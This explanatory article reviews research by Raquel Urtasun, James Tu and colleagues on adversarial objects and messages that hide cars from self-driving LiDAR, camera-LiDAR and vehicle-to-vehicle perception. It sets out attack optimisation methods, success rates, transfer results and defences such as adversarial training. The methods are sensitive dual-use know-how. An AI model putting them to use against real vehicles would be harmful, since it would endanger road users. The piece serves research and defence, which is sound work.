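# Raquel Urtasun's research on adversarial attacks against LiDAR, camera–LiDAR and vehicle-to-vehicle perception in self-driving

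## The three papers, the sensors they study and how an object is added to a recorded scene

Between 2020 and 2021 the computer scientist Raquel Urtasun, James Tu and their co-authors published three papers on how attackers can fool the perception software of self-driving cars. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) found that a single specially shaped object on a car's roof hid the car from a LiDAR (laser-scanner) detector up to about 80% of the time. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that a similar object, designed with colours as well as a shape, also hid cars from a detector that combines LiDAR with a camera, and traced most of the effect to the camera side. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021)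 studied vehicles that share sensor information and found that one vehicle sending subtly altered messages can badly degrade another's detections, though less so as more vehicles send unaltered ones.

Urtasun is the last author of all three papers, usually the senior researcher's place. Tu is the first author of all three, sharing that position equally with Tsunhsuan Wang on the paper on messages. The work comes from Uber ATG, Uber's self-driving car unit, and the University of Toronto, with some co-authors at other universities. The two 2021 papers also list Waabi, the company Urtasun founded that year, but according to a note on the first page of each, all the authors were at Uber ATG when they did the work. This matches Tu's CV, which lists a job as a research scientist under Urtasun's supervision at Uber ATG in Toronto from April 2019 to January 2021.

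Urtasun is now chief executive of Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, as Fore reports in *The 'AI superstar' CEO behind a self-driving truck unicorn* (2026). She has also spoken publicly about adversarial robustness. She gave *Invited Talk #5* (2021) at a workshop on security and safety in machine learning at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and the same year she was an invited speaker at a workshop on adversarial robustness at the computer-vision conference ICCV.

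### From laser pulses to boxes

A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives 200 nanoseconds after its pulse has made a 60 m round trip to a surface 30 m away. The direction of the beam gives the rest of the position. The sensor fires in many directions to build a point cloud, the set of 3D points where its beams hit something. It also records each point's intensity, which is the strength of the returning light.

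LiDAR point clouds are sparse. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, lists the Velodyne VLP-16, an early and widely used model, with 16 beams over a vertical range of 30°. Neighbouring beams are therefore 2° apart, which leaves a gap of about a metre between them at a distance of 30 m. Newer sensors produce much denser point clouds, but a distant car can still return only a handful of points.

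A detector is a neural network that takes a point cloud and outputs boxes around objects, each with a confidence score. Because one sensor produces millions of points a second, many detectors first divide the scene into cells and summarise each cell by, for example, the number of points in it or their average height. Many also flatten the scene into a bird's-eye view, a map seen from above. The network then produces proposals, which are candidate boxes with scores, and several usually cover the same car. The last step discards low-scoring proposals and, where the remaining boxes overlap, keeps only the best one. An attacker who lowers only that box's score therefore achieves little if another proposal takes its place.

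Researchers judge a detected box by its IoU (intersection over union) with the true box, which is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. A car 4 m long and 2 m wide covers 8 m² from above. If the detector draws a box of the right size but 1 m too far forward, the boxes share 6 m² and together cover 10 m², so the IoU is 0.6. If the error is half a metre, the IoU is 7/9, or about 0.78. Both rooftop papers count a car as detected only when the IoU exceeds 0.7, so only the second box would count.

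Under the 0.7 threshold, a car whose box is 1 m out of place counts as a false negative, just like a car with no box. Some of the cars that an attack "hides" may therefore still have a badly placed box, and the success rate depends on the threshold chosen. Tu and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020 and also plotted the share of cars found at a range of thresholds.

A false positive is a detection where there is no object. In the camera–LiDAR study, Tu and colleagues counted a box as a false positive only if its IoU with every real object was below 0.3 and it did not overlap any box the detector had produced before the attack. A box 2 m out of place on the example car has an IoU of 0.33, so the car would count as missed, but the box would not count as a false positive.

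### Adversarial examples, and why a point cloud is hard to edit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a neural network gets it wrong. Researchers first found such inputs in image classification, where changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice could completely change the network's answer. In one standard formulation, the attacker looks for an input $x'$ that stays as close as possible to the original $x$ while the model $M$ gives the wrong answer $y'$ that the attacker wants:

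$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert_p \quad \text{such that} \quad M(x') = y'$$

The rooftop attacks use the same search with a different constraint. The object on the roof can be noticeable, as long as a person could build it and strap it to a car.

How the attacker searches depends on what they know about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's internal parameters, so they can calculate how a tiny change in each input number would affect the output, then repeatedly adjust the input in the most damaging direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have these parameters. They can query the target repeatedly and keep the changes that help, but this is slow. Tu and colleagues note that even on small images, the best methods need thousands of queries, too many for a real-time attack. Another option is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a stand-in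 model, computes the attack on that model, and hopes it also works on the real target. Slow methods become practical if the attack is universal, meaning that one object works in many scenes, because the attacker can do all the computing in advance.

Early attacks on point clouds added, removed or shifted points in the data. This works on a computer but may be impossible in the street, because a scanner cannot record just any set of points. Its beams leave at fixed angles, so a point shifted a few centimetres sideways may lie between two beams, where the sensor could not have measured anything. A beam also stops at the first solid surface, so it could not produce a new point behind a wall. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) state in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* that every point must lie where a laser beam meets the surface of an object. The points on one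 object therefore cannot move independently, and changing the object's shape moves many of them together.

The stickers and printed patterns that fool cameras do little against LiDAR, because the pattern on a surface hardly affects the travel time of a laser pulse. That left two ways to attack it physically: interfere with the laser light, or put a real object in its path.

### Laser spoofing and LiDAR-Adv

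Researchers first attacked LiDAR with lasers. In a spoofing attack, a device detects the scanner's pulses and fires its own laser back after a chosen delay, so that the scanner registers echoes from surfaces that do not exist. Petit and colleagues had created fake points farther away than the device, and Shin and colleagues had also created closer ones. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues then investigated whether fake points were enough to produce a fake obstacle in Baidu Apollo, an open-source self-driving system.

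The equipment could cover a horizontal angle of only 8°, and at first Apollo's neural network did not detect an obstacle in any of the patterns the team replayed. The team then measured how well it could control the fake points and used white-box access to the network to search for arrangements that would fool it. Optimization alone succeeded about 30% of the time. Combining it with a broad sampling of starting positions raised that to around 75%, for obstacles about 5 m in front of the car. In Apollo's simulator, a fake obstacle could make a moving car brake hard or keep a waiting car at a junction indefinitely.

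Tu and colleagues objected to laser spoofing because the devices are harder to set up than an object and the fake points are hard to keep consistent while the sensor moves. This form of spoofing also has a different aim, which is to add a false obstacle rather than hide a real one, as a rooftop object does. Hiding a real obstacle is arguably more dangerous, because the car may not brake when it needs to, whereas a false obstacle makes it brake unnecessarily.

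The rooftop attack builds directly on LiDAR-Adv, the method in the 2019 paper on adversarial objects. Cao and colleagues started from a cube, simulated how a scanner would record it, and adjusted its surface until Apollo's detector missed it. The detector missed objects 50 cm across in 32 of 45 combinations of position and orientation (71%), and objects 75 cm across in 23 (51%). The team could also make the detector mislabel an object as, for example, a "pedestrian".

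Tu's team criticised LiDAR-Adv for fitting its object to a single frame (one sweep of the scanner), so that the object might not work in another scene. They added that the evaluation used a small in-house dataset of a few hundred frames. The criticism is partly fair, because Cao and colleagues say they used a single frame to demonstrate feasibility. But they also optimized one object over a set of positions and orientations, 3D-printed it, put it on a road and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past it. Apollo missed the printed object in all 36 frames but found an ordinary box of the same size in 12 of 18, so the object still worked when the viewpoint changed. However, LiDAR-Adv did not test its object across many different traffic scenes, and the object could hide only itself. The 2020 rooftop paper addressed both limitations, but only in simulation, so LiDAR-Adv still has the stronger physical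 evidence.

### Putting an object on a recorded car

Both rooftop papers start from real recordings and add the object by computer. Both use KITTI, a public collection of street scenes that Andreas Geiger, Philip Lenz and Urtasun published in 2012. It contains LiDAR point clouds and 3D boxes that mark the objects in view of the recording car's front camera. For the 2020 paper, Tu and colleagues used only the cars and treated each car in each scene as a separate sample. They dropped any car with fewer than 10 points, which left 6,864 cars for training and 6,544 for validation, and they evaluated all boxes from a bird's-eye view.

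They chose the roof because gravity holds the object in place there, it does not get in the way of neighbouring traffic, and another vehicle is less likely to block it from view than an object on the bonnet or boot. People also carry canoes, bicycles and furniture on the roof, so a strange shape there can occur with no attacker involved.

The first problem is to find the roof. A scanner records only the surfaces that face it, and from a few dozen points on the back and one side of a car it is not obvious where the roof is. The team had an internal library of vehicle models, and represented each one as a signed distance function, a formula that gives the distance from any point in space to the surface of the car and equals zero on the surface itself. With principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, they reduced the variation among these models to a short list of numbers,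 $z$. Changing $z$ morphs one car shape smoothly into another. For each recorded car they then looked for the shape that passes as closely as possible through the recorded points $P$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_{p \in P} F(p;\theta(z))^2$$

Here $F$ is the distance from point $p$ to the surface of the car that $z$ describes, so the best $z$ brings all these distances closest to zero. The team converted the result into an ordinary 3D model and treated everything within 20 cm of its highest point as the roof.

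The object is a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. The program places it at the centre of the roof and turns it to match the car's heading, so it sits the same way on every car. The program then traces the rays that the scanner would have sent in that direction, using the beam angles of the Velodyne HDL-64E, which the KITTI team used to record the scenes. It calculates whether and where each ray hits a triangle, and adds the hits to the original scan as new LiDAR points. A formula gives each hit's position from the corners of the triangle, so the attacker can also work backwards from the detector's score to find changes in shape that would lower it.

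The simulation follows the geometry of the LiDAR beams, which addresses the main criticism of editing points directly. However, the 2020 paper adds the new points without removing any old ones, so a beam that hits the object can keep its original point on whatever stood behind it. A real beam would have stopped at the object. Cao and colleagues had already removed such hidden points in LiDAR-Adv, and Tu and colleagues removed them in the camera–LiDAR paper by comparing depths and discarding the farther point. For an object on a roof, the leftover points would mostly lie beyond the car, so the effect on the 2020 results is probably small, but none of these papers measures it.

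Tu's team generated the rays from the sensor's specifications, so they are also cleaner than real ones. Cao and colleagues had considered this option but preferred to take the ray directions from a real scan, because they thought specifications may not capture a real sensor's noise and fluctuations.

The largest omission is the object's material, which affects how much laser light its surface sends back. The simulation models only shape, so Tu and colleagues attacked versions of the detectors that do not use the intensity of the returned light. The camera–LiDAR paper also leaves out transparency, reflective materials and shadows, which would have required much heavier simulation of light. Some detectors, including Apollo's, do use intensity, and they might still detect an object with the right shape but the wrong material.

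## Hiding a car from LiDAR with an object on its roof

To make an object that hides the car beneath it, Tu and colleagues started with a sphere and used a search program to reshape it. The sphere is a mesh of 320 triangles with 162 vertices. The program can move each vertex separately, but all of them must stay inside a box 1.4 m long, 1.4 m wide and 1 m high. It can also slide the whole object up to 10 cm along or across the roof, but not up or down, because the object would then float above the roof or sink into it.

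### What the search minimises

The program needs a single number, called a loss, that falls as the detector becomes less likely to find the car. Because another proposal can replace a suppressed one, the team included every proposal with a score above 0.1 and an IoU above 0.1 with the car's true box:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{(y,s)} -\,\mathrm{IoU}(y^*, y)\,\log(1-s)$$

Here $y^*$ is the true box, $y$ is a proposal's box and $s$ is its score, between 0 and 1. If the attack cuts the score of a proposal with an IoU of 0.8 from 0.9 to 0.2, the proposal's contribution to the loss falls from $-0.8 \ln 0.1 = 1.84$ to $-0.8 \ln 0.8 = 0.18$. A proposal with a score of 0.9 but an IoU of 0.2 would contribute 0.46, so the search concentrates on boxes that fit the car well. It also concentrates on confident proposals, because the logarithm makes the loss rise steeply as a score approaches 1.

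A second term discourages spikes. For each vertex $v_i$, it takes the distance to $\bar{v}_i$, the average position of the neighbouring vertices, and squares it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.001 \sum_i \lVert v_i - \bar{v}_i \rVert^2$$

The weight of 0.001 makes this penalty very mild. If all 162 vertices stuck out 10 cm from their neighbours, the term would add only about 0.0016, compared with 1.84 from a single confident proposal. The penalty therefore does little to prevent jagged shapes, which caused problems when other researchers moved such objects into more realistic settings.

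A white-box attack can calculate how to move each vertex only if small movements of the LiDAR points change the detector's input smoothly. PIXOR, a detector that Urtasun and two colleagues published in 2018, divides the scene into 3D cells and records only whether each cell contains a point. If a point moves 1 cm and stays in the same cell, the input does not change, so the attack cannot calculate which way to move the vertices.

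For such detectors the team used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the detector's outputs. It keeps 16 candidate objects and scores each by averaging about 100 detector runs. It then carries the best candidate over unchanged and replaces the other 15 with new ones, made by mixing the vertices of two earlier candidates and sometimes adding random changes. Each generation therefore takes about 1,600 detector runs, so in practice an attacker would need their own copy of the detector and would run the search in advance.

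To check how much the cruder search weakens the attack, the team built a variant of PIXOR that records the density of points in each cell, so that both methods could be used on it. Both reduced detection by almost the same amount. An undeformed sphere of the same size had little effect, so on this detector the reduction came mostly from the object's shape.

### Why 80% is not a general figure

An attack succeeds if the object makes the detector miss a car it would otherwise find. Tu and colleagues tested four detectors that represent the point cloud in different ways. Besides the two versions of PIXOR, they used PointRCNN, which works directly on individual points, and PointPillar, which groups points into vertical columns and summarises each column with a small neural network.

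In the table, each column is an object designed for one detector, and each row is the detector that it then faced.

| Detector attacked | PIXOR object | PIXOR (density) object | PointRCNN object | PointPillar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 66.4% | 33.3% | 54.9% |
| PIXOR (density) | 66.0% | 80.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| PointRCNN | 20.1% | 20.0% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| PointPillar | 8.2% | 7.7% | 20.5% | 57.5% |

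The headline success rate of 80% matches the result for the density variant of PIXOR, the most vulnerable of the four detectors. Even an object designed for PointRCNN worked against it only 32.3% of the time, and the result in the 2021 camera–LiDAR paper was weaker on another LiDAR-only detector.

According to the team, nearby cars are hard to hide from PointRCNN because it treats every LiDAR point as a possible starting place for a box. A nearby car returns many points, which produce many proposals, and the object would have to suppress all of them. The map of successes fits this explanation, since the attack almost never hid cars close to the sensor and worked much more often on distant cars, which return fewer points.

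Nearby cars were the easiest to hide from the density variant of PIXOR but the hardest to hide from standard PIXOR. Tu and colleagues suspect that the density input gives the attacker finer control where there are many points, but they did not test this. Distance matters for safety because a detector that misses a car 60 m ahead has more chances to detect it as the gap closes, but may not get another chance at 10 m. A success rate averaged over all distances doesn't show whether nearby or distant cars are easier to hide.

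To test a transfer attack by someone who knows a detector's design but not its parameters, the team trained two copies of PIXOR from different random starting values. The object designed for the first copy hid 77.3% of cars from that copy and 53.9% from the second. The object designed for the second copy hid 72.1% of cars from that copy and 73.5% from the first.

The objects transferred unevenly between different detector designs. The object designed for PIXOR hid 8.2% of cars from PointPillar, while the one designed for PointPillar hid 54.9% from PIXOR. An attacker with no information about the target would do best with the PointPillar object, which worked between 28.4% and 57.5% of the time.

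The team thought that PointRCNN and PointPillar might resist the object designed for PIXOR because they process individual points before flattening the scene into a map. To test this, they built PIXOR\*, which replaces PIXOR's cells with PointPillar's columns but keeps the rest of the network and the training the same. PIXOR\* was much harder to fool than PIXOR, so the way a detector represents its input matters. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because PointPillar uses the same columns and still missed 57.5% of cars carrying an object designed for it.

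### Couches, canoes and bicycles

A deformed sphere looks odd on a car, so the team also started from 3D models of six ordinary objects. This time the search could move each vertex by at most 3 cm, shift the object by up to 10 cm and turn it to any heading. People could still recognise the altered objects, and a separate neural network that classifies 3D shapes identified them correctly.

The table gives the share of cars that each object hid from PIXOR. The last two columns are for detectors that the team retrained to resist the attack, as described in the next part.

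| Object | Unmodified | Optimised | Optimised, after training with random objects | Optimised, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformed sphere | – | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Bicycle | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
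| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |

The couch gained the most from the search, rising from 23.3% to 68.6%, and the chair gained the least, rising from 14.1% to 23.3%. The search also adjusted the object's angle and position, so these gains do not come from the 3 cm changes alone.

The first column may matter more for ordinary traffic. With no attacker, the six objects hid between about one car in seven and one in four. Roof loads are rare in the detector's training data. Some of the cars counted as hidden were probably detected, but with a slightly misplaced box. Even so, an ordinary load such as a couch could cause the same kind of error as an attack.

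### Training the detector to expect roof objects

The attack works partly because roof objects are unfamiliar to the detector, so the simplest defence is to train it on more of them. Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with a random object on one random car in every scene. This method, called data augmentation, requires no knowledge of how an attacker would search. To make each object, their program scattered 50 to 200 points around a centre, joined them into a solid made of tetrahedra, and cut random pieces from the outside.

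They also tried adversarial training. The full version would require designing a new attack object from scratch every time the detector's parameters change, which takes too much computing. Instead, they alternated between one small improvement to the object and one to the detector, and restarted from a new random object every 30 steps.

Training with random objects cut the attack's success rate from 77.3% to 14.4%, and adversarial training cut it to 10.8%. Average precision on ordinary KITTI scenes hardly changed, from 74.37 before retraining to 74.92 with random objects and 73.97 with adversarial training. The team designed a new object against each retrained detector. This is a much harder test than reusing the old object, which might fail only because the detector's parameters had changed.

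Even after adversarial training, the canoe still hid 18.7% of cars, perhaps because it is 3.5 m long and the random training objects were mostly much more compact. The team hoped that full adversarial training might fix this weakness. They applied the defence only to PIXOR, so the results do not show how much the same training would help the other detectors.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, object that adversarial training depends on knowing the type of attack in advance. This applies less to the random objects, although those are also limited to a single load on a roof. Their defence cleans each scan before it reaches the detector. A neural network estimates the surface of the vehicle ahead, and the program deletes points too far from that surface. The defence recovered 88–93% of the cars that the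 rooftop attack had hidden, and took less than 0.06 seconds per scan, including the detector's running time. When the team trained the network only on two other kinds of attack, the defence still recovered 91.7%.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment also supports the original result. They rebuilt the rooftop attack and found that undefended PIXOR detected 25.6% of the cars, close to what the original 77.3% success rate would suggest.

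### Other detectors and real objects

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got less favourable results in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*. They rebuilt the attack with its original settings and tested it on five detectors, including PointPillar and PointRCNN but not PIXOR. They measured how far average precision fell, as a percentage of its original value. The table gives their results on KITTI, with boxes compared from above as in the 2020 paper.

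| Detector | Plain sphere | 2020 attack | Cheng and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 7.1% | 12.2% | 23.3% |
| PointRCNN | 10.2% | 15.5% | 23.9% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| SECOND | 1.3% | 3.3% | 7.8% |

These percentages measure something different from the much larger ones in the 2020 paper. PointPillar's 12.2% is a relative drop in average precision, from 86.8 to about 76, whereas the 2020 paper's 57.5% is the share of cars that disappeared. Average precision includes detections at every confidence level. If an attack lowers a car's score from 0.9 to 0.3, a system that discards boxes scoring below 0.5 will miss the car, but the box can still count toward average precision. The two studies also handled intensity differently. Cheng and colleagues used public, pretrained detectors and set the intensity of every point to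 zero, while the 2020 team used versions that take no intensity input.

The comparison with a plain sphere is more informative, because both columns use the same measure. On PV-RCNN, the optimised object did less damage than the sphere that the search started from. This probably reflects the search more than the detector's strength, since Cheng and colleagues reached 14.0% on the same detector by changing the loss and the optimisation method. PV-RCNN first proposes boxes and then refines them, and the team found that a loss based on $\log(1-s)$ can become ineffective in the refinement stage when scores are very close to 1.

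They also tested the objects in street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. A plain sphere cut average precision by 29–44% on the four detectors with reported figures, and on three of those it cut precision more than the 2020 attack did. The numbers are rough because the test took its true boxes from the detectors' own output on clean scans. They still suggest that almost any unfamiliar load can cause problems for a detector working on data unlike its training data.

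Tu and colleagues wrote that an attacker could 3D-print their object and place it on any vehicle, but they reported no physical trial. In *AE-Morpher* (2024), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues examined what happens between an object's design and a sensor's scan of it. They used the 2020 method to make 200 objects for each of two detectors, PointPillar and PointRCNN. All of the objects hid the car at 15 m in the original kind of simulation. They then attached the objects to the back of a car in a more realistic simulator, where only 46% still hid the car from PointPillar and 58% from PointRCNN at the same distance.

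Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the laser beams being too far apart to record a jagged surface reliably. If the sensor moves slightly, a beam that had hit the tip of a spike lands beside it, and the recorded point jumps. They rebuilt the objects with flatter surfaces, which raised the rates to 84% and 80%. They then cut one of these designs from cardboard, put it on the roof of a Toyota and moved a 16-beam LiDAR towards it from 12 m away. PointPillar missed the car 71.4% of the time, but always found it when the roof carried an ordinary piece of cardboard. A roof object can therefore hide a real car, although the trial was very small and used a modified design.

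Cheng and colleagues also 3D-printed an object and scanned it on a small car, but they treated this as a demonstration and left it out of their formal evaluation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran more extensive physical tests with pedestrians. In *OBJVANISH*, they report that people carrying combinations of everyday objects evaded six detectors 82–91% of the time with a 128-beam sensor. They also rebuilt the 2020 method in CARLA and reported 79.3% success against PointRCNN, compared with 32.3% in the original study, but they used different scenes and a different definition of success.

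### From missed cars to bad driving

A self-driving vehicle scans the road many times a second, predicts how other vehicles will move and plans its own path, so a missed detection may have serious consequences or none. Urtasun's later group at Waabi, again including Tu, studied these consequences in *ADV3D* (2023) by running two complete driving systems in simulation.

The tests used reconstructions of 100 real highway scenes. In an open-loop test, the self-driving vehicle follows its recorded path whatever the software decides. In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the software's decisions and generates new LiDAR data from the vehicle's new position, so an early mistake can grow or be corrected.

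The team considered roof objects contrived, so they changed the shape of the nearest vehicle ahead instead. They controlled its form with three numbers and its length and width with two more, which kept it within the range of real cars, vans and pickup trucks. For each scene, they tried 100 shapes to find the one that most disrupted detection, prediction and the comfort of the planned drive. Each attack was therefore specific to one scene, unlike the universal roof object.

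In the first driving system, average precision fell from 88.2 to 80.1. Average sideways acceleration rose by 37%, from 0.194 to 0.265 m/s², and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rose by 21%. The drive was still gentle on average, since 0.265 m/s² is under 3% of gravity, but that average may include a few hard manoeuvres. In one scene, an unusually small car led the system to misjudge another vehicle behind it and brake hard.

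Shapes that the team optimised in open loop barely affected this system's detection in closed loop, where average precision stayed at 88.3. This is a reason for caution about the rooftop attack, because Tu and colleagues designed and tested it on recorded scans in which the vehicle could not react. Open-loop shapes did not harm the second driving system's perception either, but they increased its jerk by 35%, almost as much as the 37% from closed-loop shapes.

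In an experiment on ten scenes, the shapes that harmed detection most were not the ones that made the vehicle drive most roughly. When the search targeted only detection, average precision fell from 88.7 to 69.6, the largest drop of any version of the search. Jerk barely changed, however, and sideways acceleration fell slightly, from 0.261 to 0.239 m/s². When the search targeted the whole system, average precision fell less, to 75.4, but sideways acceleration rose to 0.411 m/s².

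The study measured comfort, not collisions, so this does not mean a hidden car is harmless. The team explained that collisions are too rare to guide a search well and hard to produce when the other vehicles' behaviour stays the same. Comfort is also a poor measure of the danger from a hiding attack, because a vehicle that has not detected the car in front may not brake, and its ride can stay smooth until it hits that car.

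## Attacking detectors that combine camera and LiDAR

Many researchers treated combining a camera with a LiDAR as a general defence against attacks, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. The LiDAR measures where surfaces are but records little about how they look, while the camera records colour and fine detail but not distance. If an attack misleads one sensor, the other should still provide enough information to detect another car.

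The defence assumes that an attacker cannot affect both sensors at once, but an object on a roof appears in both the image and the point cloud. Also, if a network mixes the two inputs early, errors from one sensor can spread to the final result even when the other sensor's data is good. Tu and colleagues examined both problems in a 2021 paper presented at the robotics conference CoRL.

### One object for two sensors

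Earlier attacks on combined detectors had changed the image and the LiDAR data independently, so a real object might not be able to cause both changes. Others had optimised an object's shape but ignored its colours, which strongly affect camera-based detection. Tu and colleagues optimised both shape and colours. They began with the same kind of sphere as in 2020, allowed it to grow slightly larger (1.6 m by 1.6 m by 1 m), and gave each of its 320 triangles a 5 × 5 grid of colours. They could therefore adjust 486 vertex coordinates and 24,000 colour values.

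The roof placement and the simulated laser beams work as in the 2020 paper. For the camera, the program draws the object as the real camera on the recording car would have seen it, with light from a single direction to imitate the sun. Ordinary graphics software assigns each pixel to the nearest triangle, so moving a hidden triangle slightly doesn't change the picture and provides no information to guide the search. The team therefore used a "soft" renderer, in which hidden and distant triangles also have a small influence on each pixel.

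The object also has to be hidden by anything in front of it. A photograph doesn't record distances, so the team projected the LiDAR points, which do, into the image and used a neural network to estimate the distance at every pixel between those points. The program draws the object only where it is closer to the camera than the rest of the scene.

The search keeps the 2020 loss for hiding the car and adds a term that rewards false detections:

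$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fp}} = \sum_{b} \log(1-s_b)$$

The sum covers every proposal $b$ that overlaps no real object, and $s_b$ is its score. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers its term from −0.11 to −2.30, so minimising the loss pushes these scores up. The two terms have equal weight. As in 2020, the team optimised a single object over all the cars in a dataset.

### How image features reach the bird's-eye view

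The target was MMF, a detector that Liang, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Multi-Task Multi-Sensor Fusion for 3D Object Detection*. Urtasun is the last author of that paper too, and MMF led the KITTI rankings when it came out. One network in MMF turns the camera image into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes what is in each part of the picture. Another turns the LiDAR data into a feature map of the road seen from above.

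To merge camera and LiDAR features, MMF matches each cell of the bird's-eye view to a part of the image. It finds the LiDAR point nearest to the cell, projects that point into the image, and takes the image feature there. A small network combines this feature with the distance between the cell and the point, and the result is added to the cell. Because LiDAR points are sparse, Liang and colleagues also trained MMF to estimate the distance at each pixel, and it uses these estimates as extra points where there are no real ones.

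As in the earlier white-box attacks, the search works backwards from the detector's scores to calculate how to change the object. To compare the two sensors, Tu and colleagues blocked this calculation through one branch of the network at a time. When they targeted the image, for example, the object still appeared in the LiDAR data, but its effect there did not guide the search.

This does not separate the sensors completely, because a search that targets the image can still change the object's shape, which also moves its LiDAR points. The search that targeted the LiDAR branch also had fewer useful values to adjust. Colour has no effect on the simulated LiDAR, so only the 486 coordinates could help, not the 24,000 colour values.

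### The camera as the weaker input

The team used KITTI, with 12,284 vehicles, and a new dataset called XENITH, with 77,818. A fleet of self-driving cars recorded XENITH in North American cities during the day. The tests covered objects up to 70 m ahead and 40 m to either side.

In the table, "missed" is the share of previously detected cars that the detector no longer found. "False" is the share of attacks that created at least one false positive, and "overall" is the share that caused either a missed car or a false positive. Some attacks caused both, so the first two figures add up to more than the third.

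| Detector and target of the search | KITTI missed | KITTI false | KITTI overall | XENITH missed | XENITH false | XENITH overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only, 2020 method | 31.85% | 4.84% | 33.23% | 23.80% | 10.70% | 32.60% |
| Combined, random object | 5.68% | 2.01% | 7.64% | 5.06% | 4.15% | 9.17% |
| Combined, LiDAR | 7.99% | 2.36% | 10.11% | 9.52% | 6.21% | 15.33% |
| Combined, image | 26.06% | 3.40% | 28.43% | 42.81% | 10.78% | 49.59% |
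| Combined, both | 32.76% | 4.38% | 34.68% | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% |

Adding a camera protects against an attack aimed at the LiDAR. On KITTI, such an attack succeeded 33.23% of the time against the LiDAR-only detector but 10.11% of the time against the combined one, slightly above the rate for a random object. On XENITH, the rate fell from 32.60% to 15.33%.

However, adding a camera also gives the attacker a second input to target. On XENITH, attacking the image alone succeeded 49.59% of the time, and attacking the LiDAR as well added almost nothing. On KITTI, attacking both sensors rather than the image alone raised the success rate from 28.43% to 34.68%.

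Tu and colleagues concluded that adding images makes a detector more vulnerable than using LiDAR alone. The evidence comes mainly from XENITH, where the best attack on the combined detector succeeded 17 percentage points more often than the attack on the LiDAR-only one. On KITTI the difference was only 1.45 points. Their finding that the image branch is weaker than the LiDAR branch is better supported, because it holds by a wide margin on both datasets, though they tested only one combined detector.

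The objects were much less effective on a dataset other than the one they were optimised on. The KITTI object succeeded 16.88% of the time on XENITH, and the XENITH object succeeded 18.22% of the time on KITTI. Both rates are about twice that of a random object, but far below the 49.76% and 34.68% for objects optimised on the same data. The team thought differences in image resolution and hardware probably explained some of the drop. An attack would therefore be much weaker if the attacker didn't know which cameras the car uses.

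### False cars far behind the object

Some of the false positives were cars reported far from the object, where it could not have blocked or added any LiDAR points. These errors arise because a camera records the direction of each surface but not its distance, so things that are far apart on the road can appear close together in the image.

Suppose that the object is on a car 15 m ahead, and that a laser beam passes half a degree to one side of it and hits a wall 60 m away. The two surfaces are 45 m apart. In a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, near the centre of the image, the gap between them is only

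$$720 \times \tan 0.5^\circ \approx 6.3 \text{ pixels}$$

MMF's final image feature map has one cell for every four pixels in each direction, so the wall and the object are less than two cells apart. If MMF uses the wrong feature for the point on the wall, information about the object ends up 45 m too far away. Where LiDAR points are sparse, several cells of the bird's-eye view can share the same nearest point, so the error may spread to all of them.

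Tu and colleagues gave two reasons for this. One is the network's receptive field, the area of the image that influences each feature. This area includes many surrounding pixels, so the object can affect features well outside its own outline, including the one that MMF retrieves for the wall.

The other is timing. A camera takes its picture almost instantly, but a rotating LiDAR needs time to scan the scene, and the car may move in between. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes the scanner used for KITTI, which turns ten times a second and triggers the cameras when it faces forward, so the LiDAR and camera data line up best straight ahead. The scanner reaches 40° to the side about 11 milliseconds later. If the car is turning at 20° per second, it rotates by about 0.2° in that time, enough to put a LiDAR point near the edge of the image about five pixels out of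 place unless the software corrects for the motion.

### Why the defences left false positives

The team tested three defences on XENITH. The last column gives average precision (AP) on ordinary scenes.

| Defence | Missed | False | Overall | AP without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% | 84.64% |
| JPEG compression | 43.19% | 9.45% | 49.60% | 84.52% |
| Adversarial training | 7.83% | 8.29% | 14.97% | 84.16% |
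| Adversarial training and feature denoising | 3.57% | 7.53% | 10.82% | 83.97% |

JPEG compression discards the fine detail that many image attacks rely on, but it made almost no difference here. Tu and colleagues suggested this was because they had optimised the object on cars at many distances and angles, so it could not depend on details that disappear when the view changes.

Adversarial training was much more effective, cutting the attack's overall success rate to 14.97%. The team again used a version that needs less computation, this time making five improvements to a single object for each update to the detector.

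Feature denoising cut it further, to 10.82%. This method adds blocks to the image network that replace each feature with an average of features from across the image, weighted toward similar ones. The averaging smooths out irregularities that an attack introduces. With both methods, AP on ordinary scenes fell by only 0.67 points.

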